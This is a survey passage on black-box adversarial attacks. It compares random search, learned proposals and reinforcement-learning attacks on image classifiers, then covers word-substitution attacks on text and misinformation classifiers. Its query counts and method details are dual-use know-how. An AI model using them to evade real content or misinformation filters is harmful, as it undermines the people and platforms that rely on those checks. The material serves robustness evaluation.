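Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the attack with the best score-based methods of the time on three ImageNet networks. The table gives the average number of queries for the l-infinity attack, again with a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries.

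| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 | 727 | 394 |
| SignHunter | 471 | 129 | 95 |
| Square Attack | 197 | 73 | 31 |

Bandits and SignHunter both use queries to estimate the gradient or its signs. The Square Attack's widely quoted 1.8- to 3-fold reduction in queries is relative to SignHunter alone, and the gap to Bandits was much larger. The average query counts include only successful attacks, but this hardly affects the comparison with SignHunter, which failed on at most 1% of the images. Chance can't explain the difference, since ten runs of the Square Attack on ResNet-50 averaged 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2.

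The budget of 0.05, or 12.75/255, was standard for such comparisons but produces visible changes. A budget of 4/255 makes the changes imperceptible, but it raised the average number of queries on ResNet-50 about ninefold, from 73 to 652. On Inception v3, the average rose to 1,013, and 5.4% of the attacks failed.

### Learning the settings

A computer might choose proposals better than a person can. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on the Square Attack. They kept the stripes, the squares and the random positions, but used two very small neural networks to set the size and colour of each square. Both networks take as input the number of queries so far and a running record of how often recent proposals helped.

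Yatsura and colleagues trained the two networks on a classifier of their own, whose gradients they could use. Training adjusted the networks so that each proposed square would increase the classifier's loss as much as possible at the next step. It ran 1,000-query attacks on 1,000 images ten times, which took about 10 million evaluations of this classifier. Training sent no queries to the classifiers they attacked afterwards.

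They then attacked 16 CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist adversarial inputs. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still gets right after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The table shows how much more the learned settings reduced robust accuracy than the better of two hand-designed schedules.

| Query limit | Average further reduction, in percentage points | Range over the 16 classifiers |
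|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.29 | 3.1 to 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | 2.7 to 5.4 |
| 2,500 | 1.63 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 | −0.1 to 1.0 |

The gain almost disappears with 5,000 queries, five times as many as in the training attacks. Good settings therefore matter most when queries are scarce, and people had already found settings that work nearly as well for long searches.

The same settings helped on ImageNet without retraining. After 500 queries against an ordinary ResNet-50, the original Square Attack left 8.8% of the images correctly classified and the learned version 2.9%. In targeted attacks with 2,500 queries, the original failed on 62.5% of the images and the learned version on 27.8%. But on Inception v3, the original did slightly better in untargeted attacks with 2,500 or more queries.

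The two hand-made schedules also differ considerably. The one from AutoAttack, a standard suite of robustness tests, starts with much larger squares than the original. Against a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks on ImageNet, 500 queries left 59.8% of the images correctly classified with the original schedule and 54.6% with AutoAttack's. But on several CIFAR-10 classifiers, the original worked better at 2,500 queries.

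The size network learned to shrink the squares more slowly when many proposals succeed, which neither hand-made schedule does. The colour network chose black and white squares, which move all three channels in the same direction, more often than other colours. In one example, it chose each about 18% of the time, compared with 12.5% if all eight colours were equally likely. In a separate test on one classifier, nearly all the improvement at 500 and 1,000 queries came from the size network.

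These experiments varied only the settings of a design that people had already worked out, so they can't show whether a computer would have found squares or stripes by itself.

### Random search with labels only

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. It uses only the labels that the classifier outputs. The attack starts from random noise that the classifier already gets wrong and moves towards the original image.

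In each step, the search first makes a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the label is still wrong, it moves slightly towards the original and checks again. The search also adjusts its step sizes based on how often the label stays wrong. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways moves should leave the label wrong. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much for moves of that length, and the search shortens them.

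The Boundary Attack's final changes were about as small as those of the best gradient attacks, but it needed far more evaluations of the model. On ResNet-50, it took about 1.2 million forward passes per image to converge, averaged over 20 images. A strong gradient attack by Carlini and Wagner took about 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. The Boundary Attack needs far fewer queries to reach a barely visible change, because many of the 1.2 million passes go into the last small reductions.

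Guo and colleagues list both label-only and score-based attacks. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack averaged 123,407 queries and the most efficient label-only attack in their list 30,000, compared with 1,665 for SimBA, which uses scores. By these figures, attacks without scores need 18 to 74 times as many queries. This estimate is rough because some of the numbers come from other papers and a label-only attack can stop at any distance from the original image. The label-only attacks also changed the images more, by an l2 distance of about 6 compared with 4 for SimBA.

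Later work has reduced the number of queries needed. Many label-only attacks compare directions by locating the boundary along each one, which takes a series of queries per direction. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions without locating either boundary exactly. It tests both at the same distance, and if only one fools the classifier, that direction is better.

Brendel and colleagues suggested that a learned proposal distribution could improve their Boundary Attack. Fu, Dong and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* with AutoDA, which searches for a short program to propose each step. AutoDA keeps the attack's overall procedure and builds programs of up to 20 operations from ten basic ones, such as adding two vectors or measuring a vector's length.

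AutoDA generated about 125 billion random programs. It discarded those that ignored one of their inputs or failed to move closer to the original image in a quick test. Only 0.028%, or about 35 million, passed both checks. The remaining programs then attacked a small classifier that told aeroplanes from cars, in 50 runs of up to 500 million queries each. The total of up to 25 billion training queries would be infeasible against anyone else's classifier, but each run took only about two hours on a single graphics card.

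The two best programs use 10 and 13 operations, while the Boundary Attack's proposal step uses 20. Fu and colleagues tested the programs on three larger CIFAR-10 classifiers and one ImageNet classifier. With fewer than 5,000 queries, both programs clearly beat the Boundary Attack and two newer attacks designed by people. With more queries, the better program still beat the Boundary Attack but did slightly worse than Sign-OPT, one of the newer attacks, on the ImageNet classifier and the two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist attacks.

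Since AutoDA and the Boundary Attack share a basic procedure, most of the difference between them must come from the proposals. The search still relied partly on human design. Fu and colleagues supplied three operations common in existing attacks, and both winning programs use them. They also had to reduce the initial step setting tenfold for ImageNet. *L-AutoDA* (2024) extends the idea by using a language model to write the proposal programs, which an evolutionary search then selects and improves.

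### Where random search ranks now

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, ran 29 query-based attacks from 2017 to 2023 in a common code base. This makes it a more independent test than the comparisons in which a team evaluates its own attack. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, the best methods were:

| Access | Best random search | Best overall |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Square Attack | MCG |
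| Labels only | RayS | CISA |

MCG and CISA both use surrogate models to guide their queries. PRGF, another score-based attack that uses surrogates, came close to MCG. Random search was therefore no longer the most efficient approach for an attacker with a good surrogate. The ranking looks stable, since it didn't change when Zheng and colleagues repeated the test on five random sets of 1,000 images.

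Whether the comparison is fair depends on which resources matter. Andriushchenko and colleagues object that query counts leave out the computation needed to train a surrogate, which is considerable for ImageNet. A surrogate that resembles the target is easy to obtain when both models learn the same public task, but harder when the target's classes and training data are secret. Random search needs neither a surrogate nor training data, so it is the simpler choice against an unfamiliar classifier.

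Newer networks are harder to attack. Zheng and colleagues divided the average number of queries by the success rate, and for most attacks this figure was higher on ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. The results from 2020 may therefore understate how many queries random search needs against a current classifier. Convolution alone doesn't explain the difference, because ConvNeXt is also convolutional. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to the newer networks' smoother and less fragmented class boundaries, but their evidence is two-dimensional pictures of the boundaries around a few images.

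Some images also resisted every attack or took a very large number of queries. In the boundary pictures, these images were far from any other class, which agrees with the theory for linear classifiers.

BlackboxBench doesn't cover attacks published after 2023, but later work still uses its methods as a reference. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses an image generator to make adversarial inputs. For its comparisons, it adapts six score-based attacks from the benchmark and keeps their settings. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still describes random search and gradient estimation as the two common approaches to score-based attacks.

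Researchers continue to try new shapes for the proposed changes. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) covers 1 to 2% of an image with rectangles at different angles, adding and adjusting them one at a time. The paper reports high success with few queries, and better results than existing patch attacks in several of the tested settings. These results don't show whether STROKE needs fewer queries than the Square Attack, because STROKE limits the area it covers while the Square Attack limits the change to each pixel.

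## Reinforcement learning against random search on image classifiers

The random searches described so far draw their proposals from distributions that people designed or a computer tuned in advance, and they ignore what the image shows. An RL agent could do better by learning which changes work on a particular image or classifier. Some attacks train an agent on many images and then use it on new ones, which requires extra queries for training. Others start a new learner for every image, so they make all their queries during the attack.

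### An agent trained before the attack

Domico and colleagues first train their RL Max Loss agent to find the largest error within a perturbation budget. At each step, the agent receives the current image, the right label and the classifier's score for every class. It picks five of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 photograph and raises or lowers each by up to 0.05, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the total change exceeds the l2 budget, the attack scales it back, then queries the classifier once for the new scores. If the margin has fallen, the attack keeps the change and the agent's reward is the size of the fall. Otherwise, the attack restores the previous image and the reward is zero.

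In effect, the agent is a random search with learned proposals. It draws the five values and their changes from a distribution that a neural network computes from the image and its scores, whereas a hand-designed search would use a fixed distribution.

The budget in the main experiments is an l2 distance of 0.3. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, this budget changes each pixel value by about 1.4 of the 255 brightness levels. A single step can be up to 0.05 × √5 ≈ 0.11 long, so about seven full-size steps on different pixel values use up the budget. After that, each new change shrinks the earlier ones.

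The reward gives the agent little incentive to use fewer queries. Each reward is a fall in the margin, so the rewards for a successful attack add up to the starting margin. An attack that takes 500 queries receives the same total as one that takes 100. Only discounting favours the shorter attack. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Domico and colleagues use, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one.

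They train the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm. PPO collects a batch of steps with the current policy, while a second network predicts how much reward will follow from each state. PPO then raises the probability of actions that earned more than predicted and lowers the probability of the others. To keep one lucky batch from distorting the policy, it removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion per update. This limit starts at 10% here, and training consists of 1,200 updates.

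A second agent, RL Min Norm, has no fixed budget. Its reward is the fall in the margin minus a penalty for moving further from the original image. The attack keeps a change if this reward is positive. A heavier penalty gives smaller changes and fewer successes.

Comparing each agent before and after training gives the most direct evidence of what learning adds, because the acceptance rule and the form of the proposals stay the same. The Max Loss agent's success rate rose by an average of 13.2% on VGG-16 and 9.3% on ResNet-50, both convolutional networks, and 8.7% on ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a set of square tiles. Its average number of queries per successful attack fell by up to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and up to 16.9% on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The Min Norm agent's success rate rose by 5.1 to 9.7%, but it needed fewer queries only on VGG-16.

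These gains are modest. Even if the increases are in percentage points, the untrained Max Loss agent already reached, on average, over 70% of its final success rate on each network. An earlier version of the paper reported that training cut the median number of queries by 53.2%. In that version, the agent changed only three values per step, each by at most 0.01. Such small steps make an untrained agent slow, so there were probably more queries for training to eliminate.

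### The trained agent against the Square Attack

The main result is that reinforcement learning succeeds up to 17 percentage points more often than the best rival, with 31% fewer queries. This comes from attacks on VGG-16 with SVHN images, where the Min Norm agent fooled the classifier on 65% of the images and the Square Attack fooled it on 48%. Successful attacks averaged 186 queries for the Min Norm agent and 273 for the Square Attack.

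But the agent made larger changes, averaging 0.42 in l2 length across its successful attacks, while the Square Attack had to stay within 0.30. Larger changes make errors easier to cause, so this comparison can't show which search is better. A fair comparison would count only the agent's successes within 0.30, which Domico and colleagues do not report. On ViT-B/16, where the same agent's changes averaged only 0.12 to 0.18, it succeeded on 17 to 18% of the images.

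The Max Loss agent had the same limit as the Square Attack, so its results are a better test. The results are for images the agent did not see in training, and the query averages cover only successful attacks.

| Images and classifier | Success, RL | Success, Square | Queries, RL | Queries, Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 59% | 53% | 315 | 335 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 64% | 61% | 259 | 350 |
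| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 28% | 31% | 332 | 344 |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 45% | 48% | 285 | 263 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 60% | 48% | 255 | 273 |
| SVHN, ViT-B/16 | 32% | 29% | 344 | 262 |

With equal budgets, the agent's lead in success rate for VGG-16 on SVHN shrinks from 17 points to 12, and its saving in queries shrinks from 31% to 7%. This is still a real advantage, because the agent used fewer queries on average even though it fooled the classifier on more images, presumably including harder ones. The agent also did better on both measures for the two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The Square Attack did better on both for ResNet-50 on SVHN, and the results for ViT-B/16 are split.

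Two other attacks in the comparison did worse than both. HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 12 to 38% of the images and averaged 637 to 923 queries, but it had less information than the agent because it uses only labels. Bandits, which uses scores, succeeded on 8 to 47%.

The agent performed about as well on images it had never attacked as on its training images. Against VGG-16 on SVHN, for example, it succeeded on 59% of the training images and 60% of the new ones. It had therefore learned something about the classifier, or about such images in general, that carried over to new images.

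### What the training costs

The table leaves out the training queries. Domico and colleagues do not report the length of a batch, but they cite Stable-Baselines3, a software library whose PPO collects 2,048 steps per update by default. Each step of the attack takes one query, so if they kept the default and ran one copy of the attack at a time, 1,200 updates took about 2.5 million queries. If they ran several copies in parallel, the batch would contain 2,048 steps from each, according to Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*. Eight copies would raise the total to about 20 million.

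Dividing the training queries by the queries saved per success gives the number of successes needed to make up for training. On VGG-16 and SVHN, the agent's successful attacks took 18 fewer queries on average than the Square Attack's, so making up for 2.5 million training queries would take about 137,000 successes. The largest saving in the table, 91 queries on VGG-16 and CIFAR-10, would require 27,000 successes, but the CIFAR-10 test set contains only 10,000 images.

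This calculation leaves out the queries used in failed attacks, which biases the comparison against the agent because it fails less often on these two targets. Domico and colleagues give no query limit, so the number of queries a failed attack uses is unknown. If the limit were 1,000 queries, then counting failures, the agent would need about 920 queries per success on VGG-16 and SVHN, and the Square Attack about 1,360. The agent's total, including training, would then fall below the Square Attack's after roughly 5,700 successes, or attacks on 9,400 images. On ResNet-50 and SVHN it never would, because the Square Attack succeeds more often and needs fewer queries.

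Domico and colleagues suggest that an attacker might avoid sending the training queries to the target by training the agent on a substitute model or adapting an existing policy to a new classifier. They did not test whether a policy trained on one classifier still helps against another, so for now the calculation has to include all the training queries.

### A new learner for every image

Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, avoid this overhead by training from scratch on each image. Their attack, RIBA, stops as soon as it has fooled the classifier. They contrast it with attacks that are trained in advance, such as RLAB, a platform described in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025).

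RIBA has two small learned parts. The actor proposes changes, and the critic predicts the reward for any proposed change. For a CIFAR-10 image, the actor consists of 3,072 averages and 3,072 spreads, one pair for each pixel value. The critic is a network with a single hidden layer of six units. After trying five random changes to give the critic some data, RIBA repeats these steps:

1. The actor draws a complete change to the image from its normal distributions. A squashing function keeps every pixel value within the l-infinity budget.
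2. One query gives the classifier's scores for the changed image. If the label is wrong, the attack ends.
3. RIBA stores the change and its reward.
4. It updates the critic 40 times to improve its predictions of the stored rewards.
5. It updates the actor 120 times to propose changes that the critic rates more highly.

Steps 4 and 5 use no queries. The attacker cannot see the target's gradient but can compute the critic's. In effect, the critic is a substitute for the target that only has to be accurate for changes to one image. It has about 18,400 parameters and often learns from fewer than 100 answers, so it can only roughly predict which changes are promising.

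Random search keeps only its best image so far, whereas RIBA's critic also learns from changes that made things worse. Each proposal is a new change to the original image and doesn't build on earlier steps. This makes the problem much simpler than most RL problems, where an action may affect the reward only many steps later. Krone and colleagues therefore call their method, which adapts an algorithm called soft actor-critic, "inspired" by RL.

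The reward is ln(p_wrong) − ln(p_right), where p_right is the probability of the right class and p_wrong is the highest probability of any other class. Suppose the classifier gives the right class, "cat", a probability of 0.999 and the most likely wrong class, "dog", 0.0001. A change that raises "dog" to 0.001 and lowers "cat" to 0.998 increases p_wrong − p_right by only 0.0019 but increases the reward by 2.3, which gives the critic a much clearer signal.

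Krone and colleagues tested RIBA with and without the logarithm on 200 CIFAR-10 images, using three random seeds. The logarithm reduced the average number of queries from 579 to 107 and raised the success rate from 99% to 100%.

The logarithm would matter less to a random search, which checks only whether one image is better than another. Taking logarithms never changes that comparison when there are two classes, though it sometimes can when there are more. But the critic has to predict the size of the reward, so it needs a scale on which early progress is visible. Domico's agents also learn from the size of their reward, which uses plain differences in confidence. A logarithm might help them too, although nobody seems to have tested it.

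Another setting controls how varied the actor's proposals stay. Soft actor-critic rewards the actor for randomness and adjusts that reward to reach a target entropy, a measure of spread. The usual target for 3,072 values is −3,072, but Krone and colleagues use −3, which makes the proposals about 2.7 times as widely spread if all values have the same spread. With the higher target, the average fell from 306 queries to 107. Other settings mattered much less. For example, cutting the actor's updates from 120 to 20 per query raised the average only to 120 queries.

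### RIBA against the Square Attack

Krone and colleagues compared RIBA with SimBA and the Square Attack under a limit of 10,000 queries. The l-infinity budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. The averages and medians again cover only successful attacks.

| Classifier | Attack | Success | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
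| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

RIBA clearly outperforms the Square Attack on CIFAR-10, where both fooled the classifier on all 9,498 images. On Inception v3, the Square Attack does better on every measure. If each failure took 10,000 queries, the Square Attack needed about 261 queries per success and RIBA about 320.

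On ViT-B/16, RIBA had a lower median than the Square Attack but an average about 50% higher, because it was faster on typical images and much slower on some others. RIBA therefore suits an attacker who needs only a few successes, while the Square Attack is more efficient over the whole set.

Krone and colleagues attribute RIBA's lower median on ViT-B/16 to the Square Attack's starting stripes, which suit convolutional networks but may not suit transformers. The medians fit this explanation. From Inception v3 to ViT-B/16, the Square Attack's median rose from 31 to 102, while RIBA's rose only from 66 to 79. But the explanation covers only the early part of the search. The Square Attack's average fell slightly, from 221 to 204, so its later steps evidently still worked well on the transformer.

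They also report that RIBA is better on difficult images. For the hardest 5% on Inception v3, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and the Square Attack 2,779. This advantage depends on how failures are counted. RIBA failed on eight of the 1,000 images and the Square Attack on four. If these averages leave out failures, as the paper's other averages do, counting each failure as 10,000 queries makes them nearly equal, at about 3,200 for RIBA and 3,300 for the Square Attack. On ViT-B/16, RIBA was probably the worse attack on difficult images, because its average is so much higher than its median.

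Part of RIBA's efficiency on ImageNet comes from choosing changes on a 32 × 32 grid and enlarging the result, which doesn't depend on RL. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, RIBA chooses 3,072 values instead of the 150,528 needed to change every pixel separately, and each value affects a block about seven pixels wide. The Square Attack and SimBA-DCT also change neighbouring pixels together, using squares and broad waves respectively. Comparing RIBA with a random search on the same grid would show how much the actor and critic contribute.

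Krone and colleagues also attacked a network that Bartoldson and colleagues had trained to resist adversarial inputs. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, RIBA succeeded on 18%, the same rate as projected gradient descent with 10,000 steps and full access to the gradient. RIBA's successful attacks took 1,117 queries on average, but counting the queries from failed attacks, it used about 46,700 per success. Krone and colleagues did not run the Square Attack on this network, so the experiment shows only that RIBA can match a gradient attack.

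RIBA can also send queries in batches, because each proposal is independent of the last. With eight proposals per batch, it needed 24 batches on average (about 190 queries) instead of 107 single queries. With 64 per batch, it needed 13 batches (about 830 queries). This helps an attacker who is short of time but not one who pays for every query. Krone and colleagues consider batching unique to RIBA, but a random search could also test eight changes to the same image and keep the best. They did not try this with the Square Attack.

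### Placing patches

Some attacks cover a small part of the image with a patch and leave the rest unchanged. The patch may look like anything, so it is plainly visible, but a person can still recognise the object. The attacker has to search for both the patch's position and its contents.

Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, used RL for both decisions. They first built a dictionary of 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using training photographs and the VGG-19 network. The agent makes five choices for each patch: two coordinates for its position in the image, one of the 30 textures, and two coordinates for the part of the texture to copy. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the attack is meant to raise. Like RIBA, PatchAttack starts learning from scratch on each image. It trains a new agent for each patch and adds patches until the classifier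 errs or the number of patches reaches its limit.

Yang and colleagues also used the same textures and patch sizes in Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a form of random search that sometimes accepts a step that makes the result worse. The target was ResNet-50, and each patch covered 4% of the image.

| Goal | Search | Outcome | Area covered | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | Random | 1.1% of images still correct | 5.42% | 3,522.5 |
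| Any error | RL | 0.3% of images still correct | 5.06% | 1,137 |
| Chosen class | Random | 99.8% success | 10.89% | 14,345 |
| Chosen class | RL | 99.7% success | 9.97% | 8,643 |

RL appears to need a third as many queries to cause any error, but much of the saving may come from its stopping rule, which a random search could use too. The RL agents stopped training early when their reward levelled off, while the random search probably continued after it could have stopped. Its limit was 10,000 queries for up to four patches, or 2,500 per patch. If it used all 2,500 on every patch and placed 1,409 patches on the 1,000 images, its average would be exactly 3,522.5. The other average fits the same pattern, since 2,869 patches at 5,000 queries each give exactly 14,345.

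The area covered is a better measure here, because a search that finds better patches needs fewer of them. That area was only slightly smaller with RL.

Adding textures affected the success rate much more than the choice of search did. With plain coloured patches, the random search made ResNet-50 predict a chosen class on 24.8% of the images, and the patches covered 69.6% of the image on average. RL succeeded on 25.9% with patches that covered only 18.5%. With textures, both searches succeeded on more than 99%. Yang and colleagues credit the texture dictionary for the similar success rates of the two searches.

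Training meant to make a network rely on shapes rather than textures did not protect it from small patches of another class's texture. Yang and colleagues used PatchAttack on a network trained on images with randomised textures. The attack left only 0.5% of the images correctly classified and needed 1,242 queries on average, about as many as for the ordinary ResNet-50.

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) tested a purpose-built random search against PatchAttack. Its method, Patch-RS, starts with a patch made of randomly placed coloured squares. When any wrong label counts as success, it tries four changes to the colours and then one change of position, and it keeps each change that lowers the margin. The squares and the moves get smaller as the search goes on.

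Patch-RS was far better in this test. The images were 224 pixels wide. Attacks that aimed at any error used a patch 20 pixels wide and up to 10,000 queries, while attacks that aimed at a chosen class used a patch 40 pixels wide and up to 50,000 queries. Croce and colleagues average the query counts over all images, including failures, so dividing by the success rate gives the number of queries per success.

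| Goal and classifier | Success, PatchAttack | Success, Patch-RS | Queries per success, PatchAttack | Queries per success, Patch-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error, VGG | 46.1% | 87.8% | 13,200 | 2,460 |
| Any error, ResNet | 49.0% | 79.5% | 11,700 | 3,530 |
| Chosen class, VGG | 5.1% | 72.7% | 587,000 | 31,500 |
| Chosen class, ResNet | 6.0% | 55.6% | 528,000 | 54,500 |

This test did not suit PatchAttack. Croce and colleagues allowed it only one patch, covering 0.8% or 3.2% of the image. In its own experiments, PatchAttack could place up to four patches of 4% each to cause any error, and up to ten to reach a chosen class. It also had to copy its patches from the texture dictionary, whereas Patch-RS could set every pixel to any colour. The result shows that random search with free colours beats RL with textures when only one small patch is allowed, but not how RL would do if it could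 also set the colours freely.

Random search handles this sort of problem well because it only needs to propose changes that obey the limits. In another experiment, Croce and colleagues allowed their search to recolour any 50 of an image's 50,176 pixels. A VGG network still classified 1.8% of the images correctly after this attack, compared with 13.0% after an adapted version of projected gradient descent with full access to the gradient. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so it doesn't reliably show which 50 pixels to recolour completely.

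### Labels only and noisy scores

All the attacks compared so far use the classifier's scores, except HopSkipJumpAttack. If an agent is rewarded for reducing the margin but can see only the label, it gets almost no reward until the label changes. Krone and colleagues mention DBAR, an earlier RL attack that uses only labels, but they did not include it in their experiments. *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) studies an RL attacker with different amounts of information, down to only the label.

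That paper argues that RL can exploit defences that rely on randomness. One such defence adds noise to the scores, which misleads a simple random search. Suppose the search has tried 100 changes that make no real difference. The lowest of the 100 noisy margins will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations below the true one, and the search will now accept only a change whose noisy margin is lower still. A change that truly lowers the margin by one standard deviation will pass only about 7% of the time.

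When a classifier's scores are noisy, a searcher can repeat queries and average the scores, but halving the noise takes four times as many queries. A learner like RIBA's critic might be less affected, because it fits all the stored scores together, which partly averages out the noise. Krone and colleagues did not test RIBA on a classifier with noisy scores.

### Who tuned which attack

In each of these comparisons, the team running the test had designed one of the attacks, and that attack came out ahead on most targets or on the measure the team emphasised. Krone and colleagues optimised RIBA's settings on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 images, where RIBA also beat the Square Attack most clearly. They ran the rival attacks with their designers' suggested settings. The ImageNet results are mixed, but they are a fairer test because Krone and colleagues kept RIBA's CIFAR-10 settings, except for the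 way it enlarges changes for Inception v3.

Settings can matter more than the choice between RL and random search. Changing only the target entropy altered RIBA's average by a factor of 2.9, while the medians and averages in the table differ between RIBA and the Square Attack by at most a factor of 2.2. The settings learned by Yatsura and colleagues make the Square Attack stronger when queries are scarce, but neither Krone and colleagues nor Domico and colleagues used them.

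Domico and colleagues chose the number and size of their agent's changes after preliminary experiments on CIFAR-10, but they do not report the settings of the rival attacks. Croce and colleagues ran PatchAttack with its designers' code and thank the designers for answering questions, so a faulty set-up is less likely. However, testing with a single small patch still favoured the random search.

The two attacks also differ in the kind of change they propose, and tuning can't remove that difference. Domico's agent changes five separate pixel values at a time, while the Square Attack changes whole squares. In the Square Attack paper's tests on ImageNet, scattered changes needed several times as many queries as squares. The agent roughly matched the Square Attack despite this handicap, which suggests that its training helps more than the table shows. Comparing an agent that learned to place squares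 with its untrained version would measure the value of learning much more directly.

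## Learned and step-by-step attacks on text classifiers

A search on text has to change whole characters or words, and a reader can see every edit, whereas a search on images can shift thousands of pixel values by amounts too small to see. The number of possible edits also grows exponentially with the length of the text. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, note that a text of W words with T substitutes for each word has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, which is 65,535 for eight words with three substitutes each. Testing each version takes a query to the classifier, and no measure of distance guarantees that the version keeps the original meaning.

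### Greedy word replacement

Most attacks on text therefore change one word at a time and use the classifier's scores to choose the word. Suppose a classifier of film reviews gives "The film is a dull and clumsy mess" a 96% probability of being negative. Greedy word replacement deletes each word in turn to measure how much it affects the score, then tries substitutes for the most important words first. The scores below are invented.

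| Step | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score the original | 1 | 96% negative |
| Delete each of the eight words in turn | 8 | "mess" matters most (70% without it), then "dull" (81%) and "clumsy" (85%) |
| Try "muddle", "jumble" and "shambles" for "mess" | 3 | "jumble" is best, at 80% |
| Try "tedious", "flat" and "dreary" for "dull" | 3 | "flat" is best, at 61% |
| Try "awkward", "ungainly" and "inept" for "clumsy" | 3 | "ungainly" is best, at 44%, and the label is now "positive" |

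The search ends after 18 queries with "The film is a flat and ungainly jumble". A fuller greedy search skips the ranking and tries every substitute for every unchanged word at each step. With three substitutes per word, three replacements would take 64 queries (the first one, then 24 + 21 + 18). The number of queries grows with the square of the text's length, whereas in the ranked version it grows in proportion to the length. Beam search needs even more queries because it keeps several of the best versions at each step instead of one.

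### The same edits with different searches

New text attacks often change both the search and the edits it is allowed to make, so a higher success rate doesn't show that the search is better. To separate the two effects, Yoo and colleagues fixed three sets of allowed edits, each with its own substitutes and automatic checks on meaning and grammar, and ran every search on each set. The results below are for restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and a classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018. The substitutes come from WordNet and HowNet, two databases of word meanings.

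| Search | Success, WordNet | Queries, WordNet | Success, HowNet | Queries, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words in random order | 53.9% | 118 | 72.3% | 279 |
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 91.9% | 364 |
| Full greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Beam search, eight versions kept | 67.3% | 9,674 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 89.3% | 11,015 |
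| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 96.6% | 62,346 |

The last two searches keep a population of 60 altered texts, change them partly at random and recombine the best. They are the most similar to random search of those in this test, and they use many queries. Across all the experiments except one outlier, the particle swarm used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search for a success rate only 1.2% higher on average.

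Ranking words by importance does not always improve an attack enough to justify the extra queries. With replacements from WordNet, choosing words in random order worked almost as well and took half the queries. Ranking helped more with HowNet, where it raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, possibly because a random order can use up the changes the checks allow on unimportant words.

The choice of edits affected the success rate more than the choice of search did. The full greedy search succeeded on 93.2% of the reviews with substitutes from HowNet, but on 39.5% of the same reviews with the third set, which uses words with similar vectors. Within any one set, the success rates of the best and worst searches differed by at most 24 percentage points.

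### BODEGA, a test bench for misinformation classifiers

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, built a test bench called BODEGA for classifiers that detect misinformation. It has four tasks, with about 400 texts to attack in each:

- **Propaganda:** spot a propaganda technique in a single sentence.
- **Fact checking:** decide whether the supplied evidence supports or refutes a claim.
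- **Hyperpartisan news:** recognise articles from strongly biased outlets by their style.
- **Rumours:** recognise Twitter threads that spread unreliable information.

In BODEGA, the attacker sees the classifier's scores and has its training data. BODEGA counts the attacker's queries but doesn't limit them. It rates each altered text by multiplying three numbers. The first is 1 if the classifier's decision changed and 0 if it didn't. The second is a rating by BLEURT, a language model, of how well the meaning survived. The third is the share of characters left intact, which is 1 minus the number of character edits divided by the length of the longer text. A text that fools the classifier, keeps 0.80 of its meaning and needs five edits in 100 characters scores 1 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

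In one attack, the search tried 26 versions of a sentence that opened with "Despite the hysteria of the left". Changing "Despite" to "Given" moved the classifier from 95% confidence that the sentence was propaganda to 55% confidence that it was not. Przybyła and colleagues count this as a good adversarial input. The new word changes the logic of the sentence and slightly alters its meaning, but the loaded word "hysteria" is still there, so the correct label is still propaganda.

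The table shows success rates and queries per success for four attacks, averaged over four classifiers. The query figures include queries spent on failed attempts. BERT-ATTACK and TextFooler replace words greedily, and DeepWordBug misspells words.

| Attack | Propaganda | Fact checking | News | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
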